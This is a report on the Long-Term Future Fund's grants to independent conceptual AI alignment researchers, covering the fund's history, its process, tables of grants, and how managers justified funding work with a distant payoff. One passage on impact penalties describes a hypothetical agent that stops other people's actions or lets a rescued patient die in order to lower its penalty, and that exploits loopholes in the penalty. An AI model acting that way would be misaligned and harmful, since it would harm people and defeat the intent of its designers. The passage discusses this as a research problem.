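# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to independent conceptual alignment researchers

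## What is the Long-Term Future Fund, and what is conceptual alignment research?

The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that used donations to make mostly small grants to people trying to reduce catastrophic risks to humanity, above all those from advanced AI. It belonged to EA Funds, a donation platform within the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.) From 2017 until it closed in 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Some of that money paid individuals to work on theoretical questions in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

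Anyone could donate to the fund. Its largest backer was Open Philanthropy, a big foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which had supplied about 40% of the money by August 2023, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* Open Philanthropy then replaced its direct grants with matching, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors. In EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), a payout report that publicly lists the fund's grants for a period, the managers wrote that the number of AI grants had surprised some respondents to a donor survey. EA Funds stopped suggesting a default split of each donation among its funds, so that donors had to choose this one deliberately.

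### From one manager to a team

Until late 2018 Nick Beckstead ran the fund alone and made few grants. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), a forum post from July of that year, complained about the lack of grants and news. The next month, the fund and a sister fund together gave $917,000 to five organisations, roughly in proportion to their staff numbers, according to an abstract of the Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, got somewhat more than its proportional share. The recipients were to look for ways of spending money to save their employees' time. A funder making grants like these has to trust the institution but doesn't have to judge whether a particular research idea is good.

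The Centre for Effective Altruism then replaced Beckstead with a committee. Matt Fallshaw, a businessman who also worked for MIRI, chaired it, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members and Beckstead as an adviser. The Centre's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* justified the change on the grounds that five people could put in more hours, write longer explanations and hear of more projects through their acquaintances. The committee was to make grants three times a year.

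Their first round, in November 2018, granted only about $95,500. The second granted $875,150 to 21 recipients. Applications had been open for about a month when a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000, and the managers then reopened them for another two weeks. The second round showed how the fund had changed. In EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), 18 of the 21 entries are under a person's name. Several of those people ran a project or an event, but others simply wanted to do research on their own. Zhu wrote the case for funding three independent theorists. Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote up the grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on alignment theory, and described his doubts about the research at length alongside his reasons for funding it.

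Fallshaw stepped down in July 2019 and Wage succeeded him (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, 2019). Asya Bergal, a former researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, took over in February 2021 and replaced the fixed application rounds with rolling applications. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants rose from 34 to 263 (Bergal, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, 2023). Each manager spent between three and ten hours a week on the fund, alongside a job elsewhere. When Bergal left, Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, filled in. The Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair and acknowledged that having only part-time staff made it hard to plan or move quickly, but Parikh was still its lead at the end of the period. Habryka was the only member of the 2018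 committee who stayed throughout.

### How an application became a grant

In the summer of 2023, a mathematician who wanted a year's stipend to work alone on the theory of agents, for example, could apply through a form on the fund's website. The chair assigned each application to one of the fund's managers, called the principal investigator, who weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could read the application and add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score passed a threshold.

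The funding threshold depended on the money available. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023, as donations fell behind applications. The managers invented typical cases to show donors what this meant. One was a computer scientist who had received a grant to learn machine learning safety, had little to show for it, and now wanted $85,000 for a year of agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory. The managers put this applicant just above the old threshold of 2.0 and well below the new one, presumably as much because of the poor record as the subject. They also admitted that scores were precise only near the threshold. A manager was mostly guessing whether an application would pass, and made no explicit estimate of how much good each dollar would do.

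In practice, the averaging often involved fewer managers than this. Bergal wrote that by default only one manager looked at most applications, with the chair giving a second look, and that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers disagreed about whether people should do research outside institutions, so our mathematician's chances would have depended partly on which manager reviewed her application.

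Fund managers with a personal stake in a grant stayed out of the discussion and the vote. In September 2020, for example, Adam Gleave recused himself from a grant to the Berkeley centre where he was a doctoral student, and Bergal did the same for AI Impacts, where she was a contractor. The recusal rules dealt with formal ties and could do less about friendships in a small field. A former manager, commenting under Bergal's post, was sceptical of money going mainly to people in existing social circles with little supervision.

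The managers only recommended grants, which the Centre then had to approve. In the spring 2019 round, the Centre turned down one grant to an individual because the request did not meet the legal requirements, and a private donor eventually paid instead. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median reply to applicants took 29 days, and some took far longer.

The last step was to publish a record of the grant. In the early years, the manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote anything from a paragraph to several pages about it, so readers mostly saw the argument of its strongest supporter. Bergal later stopped requiring these write-ups, the fund began listing its grants in a database, and grantees could ask to be left off the public list.

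### Why small grants, and why to individuals

In the September 2020 report, the fund's managers claimed a comparative advantage in making small grants to individual researchers. They argued that individual donors cannot easily give to a lone researcher, and that large foundations such as Open Philanthropy were less active in grants of this size. The Long-Term Future Fund made the same case at greater length in December 2024. It argued that most big funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that others kept to established research areas, opened applications only at certain times, or worried too much about publicity to back unusual projects.

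The fund was asking for donations, which is a reason to discount its claim a little, but a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy gave it some support. Writing in a personal capacity in the public discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), the grantmaker put the overlap between the fund's better applicants and Open Philanthropy's at around 10%. They also noted that Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research and only one staff member working full-time on such grants. So a theorist without connections had few other places to apply.

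The managers also practised hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. In a public question session, Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Gleave said individuals suit this approach because employers avoid candidates who might turn out either brilliant or useless, since dismissing people is painful. A grant lets such a person build up a body of work first, and the funder can decline to renew it. Habryka gave another reason to fund individuals. The fund's light checks were fine for small sums, but he did not think the managers could assess an organisation well enough to justify giving it $500,000 a year.

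Gleave was nonetheless wary of long careers outside institutions. He thought it hard to do great work alone and wanted a good argument that no organisation would suit the applicant. Other managers worried more about how institutions affect research. In the September 2020 report, Habryka gave the example of peer review. He had spoken to authors who had to cut their papers' main contributions to alignment, or add simulations whose results anyone could have predicted. He noted that most of his colleagues did not share his scepticism about work that stays close to mainstream machine learning.

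### The closure in 2026

As of October 2026, the fund accepts neither applications nor donations. Its former page, EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund*, now has only a notice that the fund has closed and that the Transformative AI Fund replaces it. The managers had decided to step back. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they chose not to hand the name to strangers because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

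Some of the reasons for stepping back bear directly on grants to lone researchers. Other funders had by then set up large AI safety programmes, which narrowed the gap the fund once filled. The manager who wrote the announcement also found that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, caused the Centre the most legal work and risk, and had gradually begun to consider only grants the Centre could comfortably handle.

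About $3.7 million remained. The managers are directing roughly $2.8 million of it to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Habryka where evaluators recommend projects and funders decide whose recommendations to follow. The other $0.9 million or so is seed money for the successor fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, that fund has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and still accepts applications from individuals. But its founders think the field has many ways to train people and too few new organisations to employ them. It is not yet clear how theorists who work alone will do there. EA Funds has promised a first report on the fund's grants before the end of the year.

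### What conceptual alignment researchers do

Conceptual alignment research relies on definitions, arguments and mathematics, with little or no experiment on current models. Much other alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how it behaves, change something and measure again. Zhu's 2019 write-ups used the phrase "deconfusion research", which fits because people use words like "safe" or "goal" about AI without knowing exactly what they mean, and the research tries to work that out.

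In his 2019 application, for example, Turner asked what equation describes an agent changing its environment, so that limiting such change would keep a paperclip maximiser to a few thousand paperclips. The paperclip maximiser is a common thought experiment in this literature about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything within reach into them.

A first attempt is easy to write down. Let R(s) be the number of paperclips in a state of the world s, let s₀ be the state at the start, and let d measure how different two states are. Then reward the agent with

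R(s) − λ · d(s, s₀)

where λ sets how heavily change counts against it. The trouble is that the world changes by itself. This agent loses reward for the weather and for everything other people do, which gives it a reason to stop them. So replace s₀ with the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing. That takes care of the weather, but suppose the agent has saved a dying patient on the way to its goal. Had it done nothing, the patient would be dead, so it can now reduce its penalty by letting the patient die after all. And neither version settles what d should measure. Stirring the air in a room moves a vast number of molecules and matters to nobody, whereas changing one password might matter enormously.

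One could train a current model with either formula in a simulated room and count the vases it breaks, but the result would only be informative about that room. The experimenter picked broken vases as the measure because everyone can see that they are bad, and the open question is which measure to trust where nobody can check by looking. A weak agent may also respect the penalty only because it never finds the loophole, while the formula is meant for agents clever enough to find it. Experiments can still be useful because a single clear failure is enough to rule out a proposed definition, though repeated successes don't show that the definition is right.

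Agent foundations, the part of this work furthest from actual systems, is the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, decide and relate to the world they are part of. The usual textbook model separates the agent from its environment: the agent acts on the environment and receives observations from it. But a real machine is part of its environment. It is made of the same stuff, it may be able to alter its own workings, and it cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it. It is not obvious what it means for such a machine to have a goal or make a choice, and researchers need to define these things before they can measure them.

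Researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, meaning that they do not yet agree on the basic concepts, the important questions or what would count as progress. For example, Habryka recommended the grant to Turner even though he thought this line of research was unlikely to help with the core of the problem. He relied on other researchers who thought it would help.

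The payoff horizon is the time between paying for research and when it could make an AI system safer. It is long for Turner's question because someone must find a definition that survives objections like the ones above, someone must work out how to compute it, at least roughly, for a large neural network, and then a developer has to adopt it. The work can stall at any of these steps. A grant for six months or a year runs out long before the last one, so a manager deciding whether to renew it has to judge the research by something other than whether it has made an AI system safer.

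## Which conceptual researchers did the fund pay, and how much?

Between April 2019 and April 2024 the fund awarded about $2 million to individuals for conceptual alignment research, in 41 grants to 33 people. That was about 8% of the money it gave away in those years. More than a fifth of the $2 million went to John Wentworth, who works alone on the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that many different minds and learning systems will converge on similar high-level concepts, because the world's structure favours them. A looser definition of "conceptual" would add about $1 million to the total.

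### The 2019 grants

The three theorists Zhu supported in April 2019 were Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. Each got $30,000, the same as Turner. Kunapuli wanted to learn about safe exploration from how organisms and ecosystems survive mutations. Srinivasan hoped to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, and Girardo was looking for the basic elements of abstraction.

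Zhu found two more theorists for the next round. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 to study self-reference with category theory, and Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics doctoral student, received $20,000 to study complex systems at several scales. Zhu had founded a software company with Srinivasan, and he disclosed that he and Siegenfeld had been friends since they were undergraduates.

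In the public discussion of the August round, one reader said that hardly any of the people with independent AI safety grants had written much online. The reader would have preferred to fund people who left interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, such as Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Evan Hubinger, Morgan Sinclaire and Ofer G. A fund manager agreed but said that few such people applied, and that some of the grantees had come through Zhu's networking. One of the five wrote that the fund had turned down their half-hearted application the round before. They were about to apply seriously but knew too few researchers to have any references.

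About three months later, Wentworth got his first grant, $30,000 for a theory of abstraction. Habryka (2019) wrote that one of the main reasons was how actively Wentworth posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, where several top researchers had responded to him in detail. The reader had wanted the managers to use this kind of evidence. But Wentworth had to submit an application himself, and there is no sign that the reader's comment prompted the grant. Daniel Demski received $30,000 in the same round for work on the foundations of decision theory. Hubinger later joined the fund as a guest manager and wrote up one of Wentworth's renewals.

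### The ledger

After 2019 the sums varied more. The two largest grants of late 2020, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), went to Vanessa Kosoy and Richard Ngo. Kosoy was building a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, was starting a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning. Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in distributed computing, first appears in the fund's *May 2021* (2021). *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists a grant to Alex Flint, and *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) lists a top-up to Shimi's stipend. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers sixteen months and 327 grants, most of them described in a single line each. A report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covers the following year.

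The table below lists grants to a named person, or a few people working together, for research that the fund's description either calls theoretical or conceptual or ties to a problem one would attack with definitions, arguments or proofs. It leaves out organisations, events, courses of study, summaries of other people's work and experiments on current models. The applicants wrote most of the one-line descriptions, so some of these decisions are guesses. For example, Charlie Steiner's entry is just "Support for researching value learning". He is in the table because how a machine could learn what people value is largely a question of definition, but the grant could also pay for experiments.

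| Date | Grantee | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2019 | Alex Turner | $30,000 | Limiting an agent's effects on its environment | EA Funds, April 2019 |
| Apr 2019 | Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Safe exploration in biological systems | EA Funds, April 2019 |
| Apr 2019 | Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | Provable limits on what an AI can represent | EA Funds, April 2019 |
| Apr 2019 | David Girardo | $30,000 | Basic elements of abstraction | EA Funds, April 2019 |
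| Aug 2019 | Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | Self-reference | Long-Term Future Fund, August 2019 |
| Aug 2019 | Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Complex systems at several scales | Long-Term Future Fund, August 2019 |
| Nov 2019 | John Wentworth | $30,000 | Theory of abstraction | Habryka, November 2019 |
| Nov 2019 | Daniel Demski | $30,000 | Agent foundations | Habryka, November 2019 |
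| 2020 | Alex Turner | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Nov 2020 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment | Long-Term Future Fund, November 2020 |
| Nov 2020 | Richard Ngo | up to $150,000 | Doctorate on the analogy between human intelligence and AGI | Long-Term Future Fund, November 2020 |
| Apr 2021 | John Wentworth | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
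| Apr 2021 | Alex Turner | $30,000 | Formalising side-effect avoidance | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
| Apr 2021 | Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Independent research, including on goal-directedness | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
| Jul 2021 | Alex Flint | $80,000 | Optimisation, knowledge and agency | Bergal and colleagues, July 2021 |
| Jul 2021 | Joe Collman | $35,000 | Using AI systems to help supervise stronger ones | Bergal and colleagues, July 2021 |
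| Dec 2021 | Adam Shimi | $17,355 | Top-up to his stipend | Bergal and colleagues, December 2021 |
| Jan 2022 | Charlie Steiner | $50,000 | Value learning | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Aug 2022 | Steve Petersen | $20,815 | Foundations of agency | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Sep 2022 | John Wentworth | $180,000 | Applications of natural abstraction, one year | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
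| Sep 2022 | Nicky Pochinkov | $50,000 | Theoretical alignment research, six months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Oct 2022 | David Udell | $100,000 | Conceptual research and explanation, one year | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Oct 2022 | Magdalena Wache | $62,040 | Trying out theoretical research, nine months part-time | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Oct 2022 | Daniel Herrmann | $64,000 | Doctorate on agents that are part of their environment | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
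| Nov 2022 | Matthias Georg Mayer | $24,000 | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems, six months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Nov 2022 | Johannes C. Mayer | $24,000 | Defining goals, wanting and ability for such systems, six months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Jan 2023 | Zhengbo Xiang | $30,000 | Agenda on corrigibility (AI that accepts correction), 18 months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
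| Jan 2023 | Lucius Bushnaq and one other | $72,560 | Formal definitions of modularity in neural networks, six months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Feb 2023 | Alex Altair | $8,000 | A framework for optimisation | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Feb 2023 | Tamsin Leake | $30,000 | Formal alignment and agent foundations, six months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Mar 2023 | Matt MacDermott | $24,000 | Agent foundations, three months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
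| Mar 2023 | Andrey Tumas | $30,000 | Theory of interpreting an AI's model of the world, four months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Apr 2023 | Alfred Harwood | $11,000 | Decision theory, six months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Apr 2023 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Continuing her theory, half pay for two years | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Apr 2023 | Iván Godoy | $6,000 | Study and research, tentatively in agent foundations, six months | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
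| May 2023 | Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin | $64,002 (two grants) | Modularity, continued for four months | Zhang and colleagues |
| Oct 2023 | Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas | $29,760 (two grants) | Finished work on what goes wrong when one optimises an imperfect measure | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nov 2023 | Cole Wyeth | $50,000 | Doctorate extending AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent | Zhang and colleagues |
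| Jan 2024 | John Wentworth | $200,000 | Natural abstractions, one year | Zhang and colleagues |

The rule excludes some people in the same circle. The fund paid Bushnaq's team $125,000 to study where modularity in neural networks comes from and later paid for formal definitions of modularity, but the table includes only the later grants. Logan Strohl, a harder case, received three grants for a method of patient observation meant to help people make progress in fields that have no theory yet. The fund gave alignment as an example of such a field in 2024, but the method is not itself alignment research.

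| Grantee | Amount | Reason for leaving it out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $31,500 (2022), $115,411 for a team (2023), $220,000 (2023) | A fellowship supplement, then mostly experiments on trained models | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Logan Strohl | $80,000 each in 2021, 2022 and 2024 | A general method of inquiry | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021; Bergal and colleagues, April 2023; Zhang and colleagues |
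| Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin | $125,000 (2022) | Origins of modularity, apparently a mix of theory and experiment | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Samuel Brown | $47,074 (2022), $82,298 (2023) | Could be either theory or experiment | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023; Zhang and colleagues |
| Aysajan Eziz | $45,000 (2021) | Apprenticeship with Wentworth | Bergal and colleagues, December 2021 |
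| Logan Smith | $40,000 (2022) | How rewards shape an AI's values; could be either | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Jeremy Gillen | $40,000 (2022) | Alignment in one kind of learning system; could be either | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| David Hahnemann, Luan Ademi | $26,342 (2022) | Modularity, with a computing budget | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| Joe Collman | $10,000 (2019) | Partly for learning machine learning | Habryka, November 2019 |

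### The share of the fund's spending

| Period | Conceptual grants | All grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $230,000 | $1,756,847 | 13% |
| 2020 | $280,000 | about $1.4 million | 20% |
| 2021 | $257,355 | $4,714,841 | 5% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $886,415 | $12.16 million | 7% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | $343,762 | about $5.5 million | 6% |
| Total | $1,997,532 | about $25.5 million | 8% |

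Habryka's November 2019 report has two totals that could serve as the denominator, $466,000 and $471,000, and the individual grants add up to the first. The December 2021 report also has two, and the table uses the lower, $2,081,577. For the last period, the grants Zhang and colleagues listed add up to about $5 million, which excludes $529,819 in grants to recipients who wanted no public entry.

Without Ngo's grant, part of which he was to return if he found other money, the 20% share for 2020 drops to about 9%. But the 20% also leaves out a second grant to Collman that September.

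The fund's yearly spending rose about fivefold between 2019 and the sixteen months from 2022 to early 2023, while its yearly spending on conceptual research rose a little less than threefold. Much of the new money went to institutions and training. The largest listed grant of those sixteen months was $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group on AI policy. Another $316,000 went to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. That grant helped conceptual work indirectly, since Wentworth was one of the mentors and Pochinkov, Udell and MacDermott all received their own grants after the programme.

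Including the borderline grants would bring the total to about $3 million and the overall share to about 12%. The true figures could be higher, because 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked Bergal and colleagues to leave them out of the April 2023 report. Altair's only listed grant from 2022 to 2024 is the $8,000 one, but he could have received others that were never public.

### How the grants changed in size and length

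The median conceptual grant was $30,000 both in 2019 and from January 2022 to April 2023. In 2019, seven of the eight grants were for exactly $30,000, which looks more like a standard award than seven separate budgets.

Later grants of the same size covered less time. In August 2019 Zhu expected Gietelink Oldenziel's $30,000 to pay for about a year and a half of research. In early 2023 the fund paid Leake and Tumas $30,000 each, for six months and four months of work respectively. Wentworth's pay rose the most. A private donor gave him $50,000 for six months at the end of 2021, a rate of $100,000 a year. The fund then paid him $180,000 for one year and $200,000 for another.

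By then the managers had a rule of thumb for stipends, which Parikh set out in an appendix to the April 2023 report. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. Otherwise the manager considered changing it, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Parikh argued that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that a grant came without health insurance, an office or job security. Habryka used the same 30% discount but thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more to cover such costs.

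The rule helps explain why stipends for fairly similar theoretical work differed so much. Xiang received $20,000 a year, each of the Mayers $48,000, and Udell $100,000. A theorist's pay depended heavily on what they could have earned doing something else and on how much they asked for.

Most of the grants were short. Of the eighteen from January 2022 to April 2023, seven were for six months, and only those to Wentworth, Udell, Xiang and Kosoy were explicitly for a year or longer. Kosoy's was the longest, at two years. The fund paid half her stipend and MIRI paid the other half, which implies a full stipend of about $100,000 a year.

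### Who got renewals

Only five of the 33 people have more than one entry in the main table: Wentworth with four, Turner with three, and Kosoy, Shimi and Bushnaq with two each. Wentworth received $445,000 from the fund itself. The managers sent his December 2021 request for $50,000 to the private donor because they thought such open-ended research might fall outside what a charity could pay for.

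Turner and Wentworth are the only two of the eight 2019 grantees named in the later reports covered here. The fund did not publish the names of people it rejected, so it may have turned down the other six, or they may have found jobs, lost interest or never applied again.

Several theorists came back to the fund with more experimental projects. Pochinkov's second grant, $71,695 in October 2023, was for research on language models. That December, Kwa got a second grant of $75,000, mostly for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and Udell got $80,000 for "technical" alignment research, with a budget for computing. Turner's awards, including the one to his team, came to $456,911, nearly three-quarters of it for the two 2023 projects with trained models. The applicants proposed these topics themselves, so the shift might reflect their interests as much as the managers'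 preferences.

Grants to new theorists became rare. From May 2023 to April 2024, Wyeth was the only first-time grantee in the table funded for future research. Kwa and Thomas were also new, but the fund paid them for work they had already finished.

Collman got his third grant in July 2021. Gleave wrote that he thought the research had produced valuable insights, but that after several years of funding he would normally have expected a clearer record of completed projects. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the problems were risky, and said he would put more weight on concrete output if Collman applied again. The fund's reports up to April 2024 list no fourth grant to Collman.

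## What did fund managers say about work with a distant payoff?

Fund managers wrote mostly about the researcher and seldom about the payoff. In the payout reports of April 2019, November 2019, November 2020, May 2021 and July 2021, managers gave reasons for 13 of the grants in the main table, but they never said when the research might make an AI system safer. Some managers liked the research. Others couldn't judge it or doubted it, and recommended the grant because of the applicant's past work or because people they trusted thought well of it.

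### Hubinger's case for Wentworth

In spring 2021 the fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to build tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at MIRI, wrote up the grant in the fund's May 2021 report. He based his case for it on his own view of the work, Wentworth's record, and the opinion of other researchers.

Hubinger's inside view, meaning his own view of the proposal, was very favourable. The project built on "Alignment By Default", his favourite of Wentworth's posts. The post argues that the concepts people use may be such natural features of the world that any trained model would probably arrive at similar ones. In that case, a model could turn out aligned without anyone solving the alignment problem. Hubinger thought a better understanding of abstraction would help people see how models work internally. He also thought the research would help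 show how likely alignment by default is, which matters a good deal for the field's strategy.

The second use is a fairly good answer to the worry about distant payoffs. If someone shows that the hypothesis is false, people who were counting on it can change their plans at once, before anyone builds a safe system. But Hubinger added that he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own mind much on this question, so he expected little from the use that might have paid off soonest.

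Hubinger wrote that he would have supported the grant even if he hadn't found Wentworth's current work exciting. Wentworth had done a lot of good work, and Hubinger thought researchers with such a record should have "a sort of tenure".

The last part was the outside view, which means judging a proposal by track record and others' opinions. Hubinger wrote that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about Wentworth's work, and that MIRI researchers were a good group to ask about agent foundations. One of these three opinions was his own, so it counted in both the inside and outside views.

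Four of the six managers gave the application the maximum score, a fifth scored it lower, and the sixth didn't score it. Only Hubinger published his reasons, so it's hard to tell why the others scored it as they did. They may have shared his interest in abstraction, admired Wentworth's posts, or trusted the colleague who knew the subject best.

### The argument from tenure

Hubinger wanted funders to offer something like tenure, so that people who had already done good work could pursue whatever excited them, even if others were unconvinced. A university gives a professor tenure after years of work, usually after asking outside experts, and then can't easily dismiss them for choosing an unfashionable question. Wentworth had much less security than a tenured professor, since he had $35,000 and would have to apply again.

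There's a decent argument for funding the person rather than the theory. If a committee only funds theories it finds convincing, theorists who need money next year will learn what it likes and drift towards it. But the committee members work part-time, and in a pre-paradigmatic field their taste is a poor guide. Paying the person leaves the choice of question to someone who thinks about it all day.

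When Hubinger called Wentworth's earlier posts good work, he meant that he had read them and thought they were good. He didn't claim that they had made any AI system safer, and they hadn't. An engineer can point to a bridge that is still standing, but a record in this field consists largely of earlier favourable opinions, so tenure adds less new evidence than it seems to.

Hubinger made the same argument in the same report for David Reber, whose project he found less convincing. Reber asked for $3,273 to build a working demonstration of an agent described in a paper by Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and colleagues. The agent is designed to be pessimistic about whatever it doesn't know, and the paper proves guarantees about how it will behave. Hubinger suspected that the guarantees wouldn't hold in deep learning. Developers choose the data,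 the training environment and the measure of error, but those choices don't let them determine what sort of agent they get, so they can't be sure the guarantees apply to it. He still valued the theory as a way of learning which agent designs are possible, and hoped it could eventually help people train them.

In this case Cohen had the record that earned tenure, but the money was for Reber. Hubinger acknowledged this but thought the same reasoning applied, because the two would work together and Cohen was keen. He also expected Reber to learn from the project and go on to more theoretical work, and the grant was small, which lowered the bar a little.

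Within months Reber had stopped working with Cohen. Bergal and colleagues recorded in July 2021 that Hubinger then recommended $28,320 for James Bernardi to do the same project for eight months, and referred readers back to his reasons for funding Reber. Two of those reasons no longer applied, because the new grant was almost nine times as large and Reber, who had the interest in theory, was gone. Bernardi did have a solid background in machine learning engineering, and Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance the project would work out. Otherwise he was relying on Cohen, whose choice of collaborator he didn't want to second-guess. One person's tenure is a weak justification for the larger grant.

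Hubinger also said in the Reber write-up that AI safety wasn't short of money at the time. A funder with plenty of money can keep paying an established theorist without turning anyone else away, but when money is scarce, doing so may mean rejecting a newcomer. The fund raised its threshold from late 2022. It later gave Wentworth $200,000 and made hardly any first grants to theorists, which is what one would expect if it were giving established theorists tenure on a tight budget. The pattern could have other causes, such as a lack of good new applicants.

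Habryka made a similar argument, but with a condition. When the fund paid David Manheim, a researcher with a doctorate in public policy and decision theory, in August 2019, Habryka wrote that he wasn't excited about the project but trusted Manheim's sense of what was worth doing, in large part because Manheim regularly explained his thinking in public. If Manheim stopped, Habryka would hesitate to recommend him again. He quoted all this in the May 2021 report, when the fund gave Manheim another $80,000, this time for a group studying the structure of AI risk. Hubinger's tenure had no test like this one, which anyone can check by seeing whether a person still publishes their reasoning.

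### Relying on other people's judgement

In April 2019, Habryka admired how Alex Turner had entered the field but had little faith in his research. Turner had read a stack of maths textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, asked publicly what to study, and started on real problems long before he had finished the usual reading. He also wrote up his ideas early enough for others to correct them. But Habryka worried that a grant would draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

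Habryka wrote in EA Funds' April 2019 report that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about Turner's work. He said he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view. Several researchers he had talked to shared his doubts, but he deferred to those who were excited. This makes some sense as hits-based giving, since a project that some informed people love may be a better bet than one nobody objects to.

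He gave another reason when the fund renewed Turner's grant in September 2020, arguing that it is generally more valuable to pursue a promising approach that many people doubt than one everybody already knows is good, because someone else will probably do the popular work. This is an argument about counterfactual impact, meaning what would not have happened without the grant. It doesn't justify a grant by itself, because most unpopular ideas are unpopular for good reasons. The fund also needs evidence that the approach is promising, which in Turner's case came from the quality of his work and from other researchers.

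By 2023 the fund had approved $220,000 for another year of Turner's research, which by then was mostly on trained models. Habryka still disagreed strongly with the directions Turner chose, but he counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had found interesting things in an area Habryka had expected to be fruitless, and Habryka wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong. Of all the managers' write-ups, Habryka's on Turner give the clearest evidence of a manager changing his mind about a line of theory because of the work it produced.

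Habryka's explanation for funding Daniel Demski was much shorter. Demski had attended summer programmes at MIRI, where he worked out research ideas that excited several researchers Habryka contacted, and the people he had worked with there recommended him. Habryka didn't say in the November 2019 report whether he found the ideas convincing himself. He quoted Demski's plan to spend the first few months finishing a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory, which gave readers a result to look for soon, but neither of them said how the paper would contribute to AI safety.

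Vanessa Kosoy's work was even harder to judge. The fund paid her $100,000 in November 2020, though Habryka said he hadn't managed to fully understand her research agenda. He relied on strong references from MIRI, FHI and a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising one. He also admired some of her other research and her critiques of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

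When Kosoy's grant came up for renewal in 2023, Habryka still hadn't found anyone who could explain the work to him fairly simply. He guessed that its main effect would be to expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, which would help other researchers choose between approaches to alignment. He warned readers not to trust this prediction much because he was largely deferring to others. The difficulty of explaining the work isn't a mark against Kosoy, since some good mathematics is hard to explain, but it means that very few people could have told the fund if the agenda was going wrong.

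The table shows what each manager thought of the research, and whose opinion they cited.

| Grant | Manager | Manager's own view of the research | Others whose opinion the manager cited | Source |
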